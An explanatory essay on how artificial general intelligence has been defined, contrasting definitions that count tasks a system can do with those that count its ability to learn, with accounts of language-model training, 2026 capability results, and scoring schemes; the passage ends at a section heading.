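# Artificial general intelligence as a measure of AI progress: doing tasks, learning them, and economic reach

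## What the term meant and how today's systems learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with intelligence as broad as a person's. A small group of researchers spread the phrase in the 2000s, and companies such as OpenAI later adopted AGI as their goal. People now also judge new models by how close they come to it, but they disagree about what kind of breadth counts. Some mean the range of tasks a system can already do, while others mean the ability to learn new tasks from experience, as a new employee does in the first months of a job. This difference mattered little when each AI system did one thing, but it matters a great deal now that developers have built systems that can do an enormous range of things, nearly all of which they learned in training before anyone used them.

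### Where the name came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the phrase in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stop. By advanced AI he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and do almost any work for which an army or a firm would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared whether they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. His definition includes both learning (the word "acquire") and the range of jobs, but he did not say what to call a machine with only one of the two.

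The phrase caught on separately, through a book. Around 2002 two AI developers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were collecting chapters on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. One was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. It implied that other AI was weak, which seemed rude to people who had built, for example, a very good chess program. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), and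 Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The editors wanted a name that would distinguish their aim from most of their colleagues' work. The opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, calls that work "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in a single specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Engineers built many of these programs by hand for one job. The best known was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as a reaction to such projects and an attempt to return to the field's original ambition. Pennachin and Goertzel likewise write that general intelligence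 was the original goal, that researchers gave it up because it was hard, and that by the 2000s they took it about as seriously as a perpetual motion machine.

Goertzel helped organise a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that many AI researchers turned out to have been pursuing AGI projects privately because they feared for their reputations, and that the workshop led to a yearly conference from 2008. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that the new label was "a pejorative" because it sorted her colleagues into those pursuing the real goal and those wasting their time. She also pointed out that much of the supposedly frivolous work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped AI as a whole. Reinforcement learning, for example, which researchers refined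 on games, is now one of the main stages in training a language model.

Pennachin and Goertzel had expected otherwise, doubting that narrow programs would ever add up to a general one, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into a whole. They also counted learning as part of the goal from the beginning. In their view, the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles by splitting each goal into smaller ones, did not qualify despite its name, because it learned nothing. Their list of what an AGI should have includes the ability to solve problems without restriction to one domain, to learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and to get better at new types of problem with experience. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume on the field's foundations likewise included generalising "to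 fundamentally new areas".

The term's promoters acknowledged that "general" overstates things. They treated generality as a matter of degree and did not consider humans fully general. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Goertzel calls the word "problematic" because any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

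### How a language model gets its skills

The systems people now argue about are mostly large language models, which work quite differently from anything in the 2006 book. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in roughly three stages during training time, the period before release and between releases.

Pretraining comes first. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, or loss:

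loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is near 0 if the model gave the right token a probability near 1, and large if it gave it one chance in a thousand. For every weight, the program works out which small change would lower the loss. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process through trillions of tokens. Nobody programs chemistry into the model, but it is hard to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook without something that works like knowledge of chemistry, and the same goes for law or Portuguese. The model's breadth comes from the text. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, notes that earlier algorithms learned one thing, such as predicting house prices or playing Go, while the public web has something on nearly every subject.

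A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make it more useful, developers fine-tune it on examples of requests paired with good responses, many of them by experts in the relevant field, using the same loss as in pretraining. The examples are far fewer than the pretraining text and much more expensive. According to Ng, making a model competent in a niche of healthcare or finance requires people to find or generate a large amount of material on that niche, remove the poor text and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest before training.

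The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a problem without a worked solution. Developers build a practice environment, such as a simulated web browser or a codebase with a bug and a set of automatic tests. The model makes many attempts, and a grading program scores each one. If an attempt scores r and the average attempt scores r̄, the training program adjusts the weights to make that attempt's sequence of tokens more probable, in proportion to r − r̄, or less probable if the difference is negative. Because nobody has to demonstrate the solution, the model can learn methods that no expert showed it. But training requires a score that comes quickly and reflects the quality of the attempt. Developers can get such a score by testing code or checking a proof, but they can score the choice of a research question only after years, if at all.

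In reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience by attempting tasks, and the results produce lasting changes in it. This happens before the system is put to use, in environments that developers build for the purpose. Ng thinks this makes progress more piecemeal than outsiders suppose, because each narrow group of tasks needs a new set of environments. He adds that a typical person has seen vastly less text and practised far less than these systems, yet copes with a wider range of tasks. This advantage is called sample efficiency, which means needing less data or practice to reach a given level of skill. His letter offers a practitioner's judgement and no measurements, and his examples of weakness, such as unreliable use of simple websites, are now more dated than his account of the labour involved.

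### What can still change once the model is in use

Run time is the period after release, when people use the finished model. The weights normally stay fixed during this period, so every customer uses the same ones, and conversations do not change them.

The input, however, does vary. A model can take in a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or results that the surrounding software adds. The probability in the formula above depends on all the preceding tokens, so changing them changes the model's behaviour even though its weights stay the same. For example, a model shown three dates in a company's unusual format will write the fourth correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning.

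What a model learns from text in its context window lasts only as long as the text stays there. Suppose a firm uses a model to sort invoices, and on Monday a clerk tells it that one supplier's refunds belong in a separate account. The model sorts them correctly for the rest of that session. On Tuesday a new session opens with an empty window, and the model makes the same mistake again.

Developers have several ways around this. In the simplest, the model writes the rule about refunds in a notes file, and the software puts that file in the window at the start of each session. A longer history would make the file too big, so some products store past conversations and notes in a database, search it for passages relevant to the current request, and insert only those. A model that can run code might write and save a program to sort this supplier's invoices, so that later sessions can use it without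 having to solve the problem again. In each case the improvement is stored outside the model and depends on the right text or tool being available when the model needs it.

Changing the weights of a system in use is possible but rare. A customer can sometimes pay for extra fine-tuning, and developers may train the next version on records of past conversations, but both are further rounds of training. Updating the weights continually for each user would require a separate version for each, and the updates could damage older skills or make the developer's safety tests of the original no longer valid. "Continual learning" usually means any lasting improvement of a system in use, whether stored in weights, notes or tools.

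### What AI could do by December 2026

These systems have achieved a great deal even though their weights rarely change after release. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 declarations behind the main theorems and found no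 errors.

In September OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries one of the million-dollar Millennium prizes. The company had formulated that result fully in Lean too, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). These results vary a good deal in how much of the work the machines did alone. According to Quanta Magazine, as cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

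In software, the best public models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Models are still far from dependable on tasks of that length, since they fail about half of them.

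Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers also gave models a task that calls for judgement, designing new tests of AI ability. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. How bad that result is depends on how often the same staff accept human proposals. Still, an engineer who can complete a three-day programming job would probably be able to design at least one usable test of such jobs. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this mix of expert performance on some tasks and failure on others that look easier. A possible reason in this case, given the account of training above, is that reinforcement learning can score code quickly and automatically but cannot score the worth of a test design that way.

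A person with this profile would be very strange, and the 2006 vocabulary of narrow and general doesn't fit it well. Deep Blue was plainly narrow. That word doesn't describe a model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, write software for days and discuss Portuguese law, but such a model may repeat a mistake the next day unless somebody has arranged for it to have a note. Whether to call it generally intelligent depends on whether generality requires learning from experience in use, or whether skills from training are enough. Even if everyone agreed on that, they could still doubt whether "general intelligence" can serve as a measure of progress at all for systems whose abilities are this uneven.

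## Definitions that count tasks and definitions that count learning

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide what a system earns credit for and which tasks matter. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) classify definitions along these two axes in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system can earn credit either for already being able to do a task or for being able to learn it. The tasks that matter can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The group, which includes the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, chose these axes to make room for its own definition, so the paper isn't a neutral survey, but the axes are useful whatever one thinks of that definition.

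Suppose two systems are tested on a list of 100 tasks and then taught 10 more that are not on the list. System A does 90 of the 100 and learns none of the new ones, while System B does 40 and learns 8. A ranks far ahead if we count tasks done, but B ranks ahead if we count tasks learned. Averaging the two success rates still requires a choice about how to weight them, because A wins only if the listed tasks get more than about 62% of the weight. If B can learn 80% of the 60 listed tasks that it can't yet do, it will end up doing 88 of them, almost as many as A, and it will keep learning tasks that A never will. Neither count measures how long that would take B, which could be a week or thirty years.

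### Definitions by task coverage

OpenAI's charter, the company's statement of its mission, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures a system by the tasks it can do, and counts only work that people pay for. OpenAI did not specify how to count "most" of the work, or which humans the system has to outperform. Learning isn't part of the definition, although a system that never learned a client's preferences would do badly at much paid work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, leaves out economic value and defines AGI as a system that can do more or less every cognitive task that humans can do.

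DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris tried to define AGI more exactly in 2023 with a framework called "Levels of AGI", which rates systems on performance and generality. The performance scale starts at "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. At "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso", a system does at least as well as 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, and at "Superhuman" it outperforms all of them. A system counts as general if it performs at a given level across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and her colleagues included learning new skills among those tasks, so their definition counts tasks, and learning is one of them. DeepMind's 2026 cognitive taxonomy likewise lists learning among several faculties on which to compare AI with people.

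Later papers differ on how the framework rates language models. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives the rating as "Emerging AGI", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives it as "Competent" narrow AI. The original paper rated ChatGPT and similar systems Emerging overall because they were Competent at only some tasks, such as simple coding. That rating applied to the models of 2023 and is of little use for models that can now finish a three-day programming job.

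### The argument that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a coverage definition to argue that current language models already qualify as AGI. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and remove demands that no individual person meets. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they argue that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, resemble a human brain or surpass human ability.

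That leaves breadth across several fields and competence within them. Chen and his co-authors think we should look for these in machines as we do in other people, by watching what they say and solve, without first examining how their minds work. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is holding a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell a machine from a person. In one such test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier is expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because so few people achieve it. They judged that models had reached the lower two tiers.

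Their argument most relevant to learning is a reply to the objection that models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength is just as good a player as one who took one year. The two are equally strong at chess, but the objector thinks intelligence is shown by how fast someone reaches that strength, which makes the one-year player plainly more intelligent. The reply follows from a coverage definition and gives no reason to adopt one. The analogy also leaves out that both players would go on learning from every game they played.

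Philosophers raised other problems in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story found that the definition shifts, because the authors define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics say that a model lacks a body, they answer that requiring one is anthropocentric. There is no contradiction if the word "cognitive" already excludes movement, but then the authors could have said so, and the charge of bias adds nothing to their argument.

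Tim Maudlin objects to defining intelligence by performance. A large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist of giving good answers, and it matters how a system produced them. This seems right about the concept of intelligence, but it has less force as evidence about language models. They contain no such table, and one that covered every conversation would be larger than the visible universe. The objection applies to definitions that count learning as well as those that count tasks, if they judge learning purely by behaviour, because a table with an entry for every possible history of a conversation would also appear to learn from its mistakes.

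Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, rejects the comparison with people on different grounds. He argues that we have no explanation for clever human behaviour other than intelligence, but we know that language models work by statistical optimisation of the next token, and this explains their behaviour without intelligence. However, the training rule explains how a model got its weights and very little about what they do when the model works through a proof. Vannacci would accept evidence of AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour, so a machine that engineers fully understood could never pass his test, however able it was.

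The reply closest to the learning side is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing the meaning of the term, which they say always meant flexibility and transfer to new situations, never success on a fixed set of tests. The history partly supports them. Pennachin and Goertzel included learning in 2006, but Gubrud's earlier definition was largely about replacing people in jobs. They also cite an experiment on rating the reliability of news sources, in which language models often reached the same final ratings as people but used different criteria, and gave confident ratings where people held back for lack of evidence. This is a good reason not to assume that models which give the same answers as people reach them in the same way. They also played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations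 of known techniques, often on obscure problems, a description that no longer fits after the proofs of late 2026.

### A score out of one hundred

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, replace this sort of overall verdict with a score. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. They base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrower ones. The score covers ten broad domains, each worth 10 points that are split among narrower abilities. A grader decides whether the system can do the tasks for each narrower ability, and a system with 100 points is an AGI.

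| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
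| Working memory | Extend a list of numbers, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal or copy a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
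| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning. The domain has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which a person sorts cards without being told the rule and has to learn it from hearing only whether each choice was right.

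The long-term memory storage domain also tests learning. In one example, a user asks for a balance sheet in the new format that the team discussed earlier in the week. Another part tests whether a system remembers a person's corrections and applies them later without a reminder. The invoice-sorting model in the previous section failed to do this. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10 in this domain.

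This list of tasks includes learning but gives it little weight. Storage and adaptation together make up 11 points, so a system with neither could still score 89. If 11% of the marks in the invented contest went to learning and the rest to the listed tasks, System A would beat System B by about 80 to 44. Some of the weights are hard to defend. Adaptation, for example, earns 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. The authors weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia", and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. If that warning is right, I think readers have to treat the profile as the main result.

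Developers make up for missing memory with workarounds such as long context windows and searchable stores of notes. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality, and they would prefer something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But their definition is a list of tasks, and a system with well-kept notes might remember a user's corrections perfectly well. Graders would then have to decide whether to mark what the system does or how it does it, which is Maudlin's problem again. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different scores. The published low marks for hearing, vision and memory are also out of date, since they apply to models from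 2025 or earlier.

### How to combine uneven scores

Adding up domain scores assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 100% in eight domains and zero in two. Its arithmetic mean, the sum divided by ten, is 80%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is zero, because any zero makes the product zero. A system that scores 70% in every domain has a mean of 70% by both methods, so it ranks below the first system by arithmetic mean and above it by geometric mean.

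Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous, since a mind without long-term memory is not general however much it knows. He uses a family of averages that contains both methods:

M(p) = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. Lower values give weak domains even more influence, and as p approaches −∞ the result approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one percentage point above the figure in the table.

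The stricter numbers are less reliable than they look. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the true value is zero because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. He gets 16% by replacing that zero with a floor of one in a million. A floor of one in a thousand, which seems no less reasonable for a test with a handful of questions, would give about 31%. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to improvements in memory. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30% lifts it from 16% to about 55%, but adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean. Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning benchmark, but this is weak support because percentages from unrelated tests aren't directly comparable.

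Psychologists have a reason for combining scores that may not carry over to AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that psychology already has a definition of general intelligence, which AI researchers have largely ignored. Across large groups of people, those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, and the definition rests on "g", the common factor that accounts for this pattern. A person's total score is informative because it helps predict how they will do on tests they haven't taken. *Defining Intelligence* extends the idea to machines by treating AGI as what the performances of artificial systems have in common. It concludes that the evidence so far fits artificial "achievement and expertise" better than intelligence. On this approach, a researcher needs results from many systems before calling any of them general. When a system's abilities are as uneven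 as GPT-5's, its total score is also a poor guide to any particular one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that general intelligence is a unified capacity.

### Definitions by learning

The best-known formal definition looks at first as if it belongs on the learning side. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter described intelligence in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

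Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

The agent is π. An environment, μ, is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a stock market, provided that a computer could in principle simulate it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one with a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

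The formula doesn't measure learning directly. An agent that already knows how to behave in a maze collects more reward than one that has to explore, so it scores higher. Learning helps only indirectly, because there are infinitely many environments and the agent isn't told which one it is in. To do well across them, it has to work out its situation as it goes. This may be why scholars read the definition in opposite ways. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat generalisation as central to it, while Goldfeder and colleagues complain that it favours ability over adaptability. On the map, the definition belongs on the doing side, with the widest possible scope.

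Goldfeder's group also calls the definition infeasible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But the theorem weights all problems equally, while Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which allows one agent to be better than another overall. However, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran observes on Daily Nous that the ranking then depends on a particular weighting of problems, which one may not accept. No program can compute K in general, so researchers can also only approximate the measure.

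Pei Wang, an AI researcher who helped found the AGI field, includes learning in his definition of intelligence, which is the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The condition of insufficient knowledge and resources excludes a machine that succeeds by trying every possibility. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, builds on this definition with an axiom that a system which cannot learn is not intelligent. In Xu's terms, a system adapts if its performance tends to improve in a stable environment and its internal state changes along the way. General intelligence also requires adapting in an open environment, one that may change in ways nobody specified beforehand. Xu points out that a system can solve many problems without learning, because programmers can tell it how.

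Under Xu's definition, whether a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence after training depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the model, whose weights are fixed after training, it shows intelligence during training and none afterwards. If the system also includes the notes and tools around the model, its state changes in use and its performance may improve with it, so it seems to satisfy Xu's conditions to some extent.

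François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC puzzles, asks how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, taking account of what the learner already had and how hard the generalisation was. With some subscripts left out, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ prob(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

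The three terms inside the sum matter most, and each is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard.

- P stands for priors, the part of that program which the system already contained before it began to train on the task. In people this includes whatever evolution supplied.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system received in training. An example that it could already have predicted adds nothing.
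- GD stands for generalization difficulty, the part of the solution that even a perfect grasp of the training examples would leave out. It is zero if the final test merely repeats the training.

C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system up to θ, the skill the tester requires, and prob(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The weight ω reflects how much the tester values the task.

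Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and reach the same level of skill, with a generalization difficulty of 0.6 for both. Chollet's measure divides that difficulty by the sum of a system's priors and experience. The first system had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second had priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.5, so it scores about 0.67. The measure rates the first as three times as intelligent on this task, though both play equally well. Pretraining lowers a language model's score, as a prior if measurement starts after pretraining and as experience if it starts before.

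Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real model, because they depend on the same uncomputable program lengths as Legg and Hutter's formula. Testers have to approximate them, as Chollet does in ARC by giving every participant only a few examples of a new kind of puzzle. Under this definition, a system that needed enormous amounts of data to become the world's best diagnostician might score below a less useful one that quickly became mediocre.

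Goldfeder and his co-authors propose a measure close to Chollet's but drop the word "general". Their term is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which means a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure how fast the system learns. They argue that a definition based on task coverage can never be assessed, since the list of tasks keeps growing. But testing learning speed also requires choosing tasks, and they leave open what makes a task useful. Speed also differs from Chollet's efficiency. A system that learns a task in an hour from a million examples is fast but inefficient in its use of examples, so people who agree on measuring learning can still rank two systems differently.

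### The employment test

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a definition that combines doing and learning. He wrote that a machine with human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid", and he suggested testing this with jobs instead of Turing's conversation. Goldfeder's group quotes the sentence about paid tasks and treats the test as economic, which makes it look much like the definition in OpenAI's later charter.

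Nilsson, however, wanted engineers to pass the test with general-purpose systems that people could educate, rather than with a separate program for each job. These systems would start with a substantial but limited set of built-in abilities and learn thousands of jobs from there. People normally qualify for work in a similar way. An accountant arrives already trained, and the employer expects both competent work and some improvement over the first few months. A company that built ten thousand separate programs, together covering every paid job, would satisfy the sentence that people quote from Nilsson but would not carry out the research programme he proposed.

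### Which humans

Most of these definitions compare machines with people, and they differ in which people they have in mind.

| Definition | Credit for | Scope | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Doing | Most economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified |
| DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Doing, with learning as one task | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Percentiles of skilled adults |
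| Chen and colleagues | Doing | Almost all human cognitive tasks | An individual person |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Doing, with 11 points in 100 for learning | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult |
| Legg and Hutter | Doing | All computable environments | None |
| Wang | Learning | Whatever the environment brings | None |
| Chollet | Learning, relative to priors and experience | A chosen, human-like set of tasks | Humans, as a reference point |
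| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning, by speed | Useful tasks, human or not | Better than humans |
| Nilsson | Doing jobs after education | Paid work | People who hold the jobs |

A system's rating can depend on which people it is compared with. A system might draft contracts better than 95% of adults but only as well as the bottom 40% of lawyers. It looks like an expert compared with the public, but "Levels of AGI" compares it with people who have the skill and would rate it below Competent. Hendrycks and his co-authors say their standard is one educated person, not the combined abilities of all educated people, but they concede that scoring 100 points would require mastery well beyond a college degree.

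"Anything humans can do" is even more ambiguous. It can mean what one person can do or what somebody somewhere can do, and no individual comes close to the second standard. Chen and his co-authors insist on the first, which makes their conclusion much easier to reach. A critic who expects a single system to match the best surgeon, the best novelist and the best mathematician wants more than intelligence as broad as a person's, though that may be sensible to want from a machine that a company can copy and use everywhere.

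### What analysing definitions can settle

Close reading of this sort can expose contradictions, such as the one Story suspected in the Nature article, and unstated assumptions. Aguilera Briones observes that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" rests on at least three such assumptions: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. Only definitions based on performance supported it. Those based on psychological testing or skill acquisition did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so the exercise doesn't measure the disagreement, but it illustrates how two people can accept the same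 facts about a system and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI.

We cannot establish by analysis which definition is true. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows an approach from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that an exact replacement for a vague everyday concept could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. Carnap judged replacements by how close they stay to ordinary use, how exact they are, how much science they make possible and how simple they are. Coverage definitions stay close to how many people now talk about AGI. Chollet's is more exact, but hard to apply. The four criteria can conflict, and they don't determine how to weigh one against another.

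Carnap's own example was "probability". He concluded that people used the word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "AGI" may be similar. A researcher can report how many tasks a system does separately from how well it learns new ones, without having to rank Systems A and B on a single scale. But the two abilities might still be connected in practice. Wide coverage might make new tasks easy to learn, or a system that can't learn in use might be unable to do most jobs. Those are questions about how systems behave, and answering them takes a different kind of argument and experiment.

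## Arguments over whether learning after training is necessary

People who say that AI has to keep learning after its release may mean that a system that has stopped learning isn't general, that it couldn't do most jobs, or that it couldn't change the world very much. Each of these claims could be true without the others. If developers trained a system on every existing occupation and then froze it, it could do most jobs for as long as the jobs stayed the same, and it would presumably change the world a great deal. Anyone who thinks generality means learning would still deny that it was general. A machine that learned like a bright child but cost a million dollars a day to run would be general by that definition, but it would do hardly any jobs. Writers often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

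### Two senses of "general"

A system can be general because it learns many kinds of things at run time, or because developers can train it beforehand on a very wide range of tasks. Current language models are general in the second sense and much less so in the first. A mouse is general in the first sense, since it learns from its experiences all day, but it would score close to zero on any list of human tasks. This distinction doesn't settle which sense of "general" is correct, but it is a reason to ask how well a system works out unfamiliar things at run time instead of whether it is general.

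Seth Herd, who has studied how brains carry out complex thought for more than two decades, prefers a definition that includes run-time learning. In *Real AGI* he reserves the term for "reasoning, reflective entities with autonomy and learning". He argues that people can think about anything with some success, that "anything" includes topics missing from their earlier training, and that thinking about those topics requires learning along the way. He counts at least four kinds of learning in people and matches each to something in AI:

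- Working memory corresponds to the context window.
- Gradual learning of facts and habits corresponds to updating the weights from experience.
- Memory for particular events corresponds to a searchable store of text.
- Learning from reward corresponds to reinforcement learning during use.

Herd counted one of these kinds of learning, and a fraction of another, in agents built on language models. His argument depends heavily on the word "anything", because very broad training might be enough if general intelligence only required thinking about nearly everything that people are paid to think about. The argument also supports the need for some kind of learning during use, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change, since his list already includes the context window. Herd says he is proposing a definition, not claiming to have found what AGI "really" is. He expects developers to add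 the missing kinds of learning fairly easily, because a language model can do most of what each requires. Some readers replied that the hard part has usually been connecting the parts of a mind.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that "a human being is not an AGI". He was using the term in its coverage sense, for a finished mind that can already do every job. People lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning continually. Sutskever thinks researchers overshot by aiming for a finished mind, encouraged by the word "general" and by the success of pretraining, which improved models at nearly everything at once. He would prefer to build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

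Sutskever also gives a reason to think that people have a better method of learning, not just a better start. Evolution may have built a lot of knowledge about seeing and walking into the brain, but it can't have done so for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, and people learn those from few examples too. This isn't conclusive, since new skills can draw on older ones, such as language and a sense of space. If he is right about human learning, a mind can start with little knowledge and do well by learning a lot, but that doesn't settle whether a machine that already has a lot of knowledge would need to learn much more.

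### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

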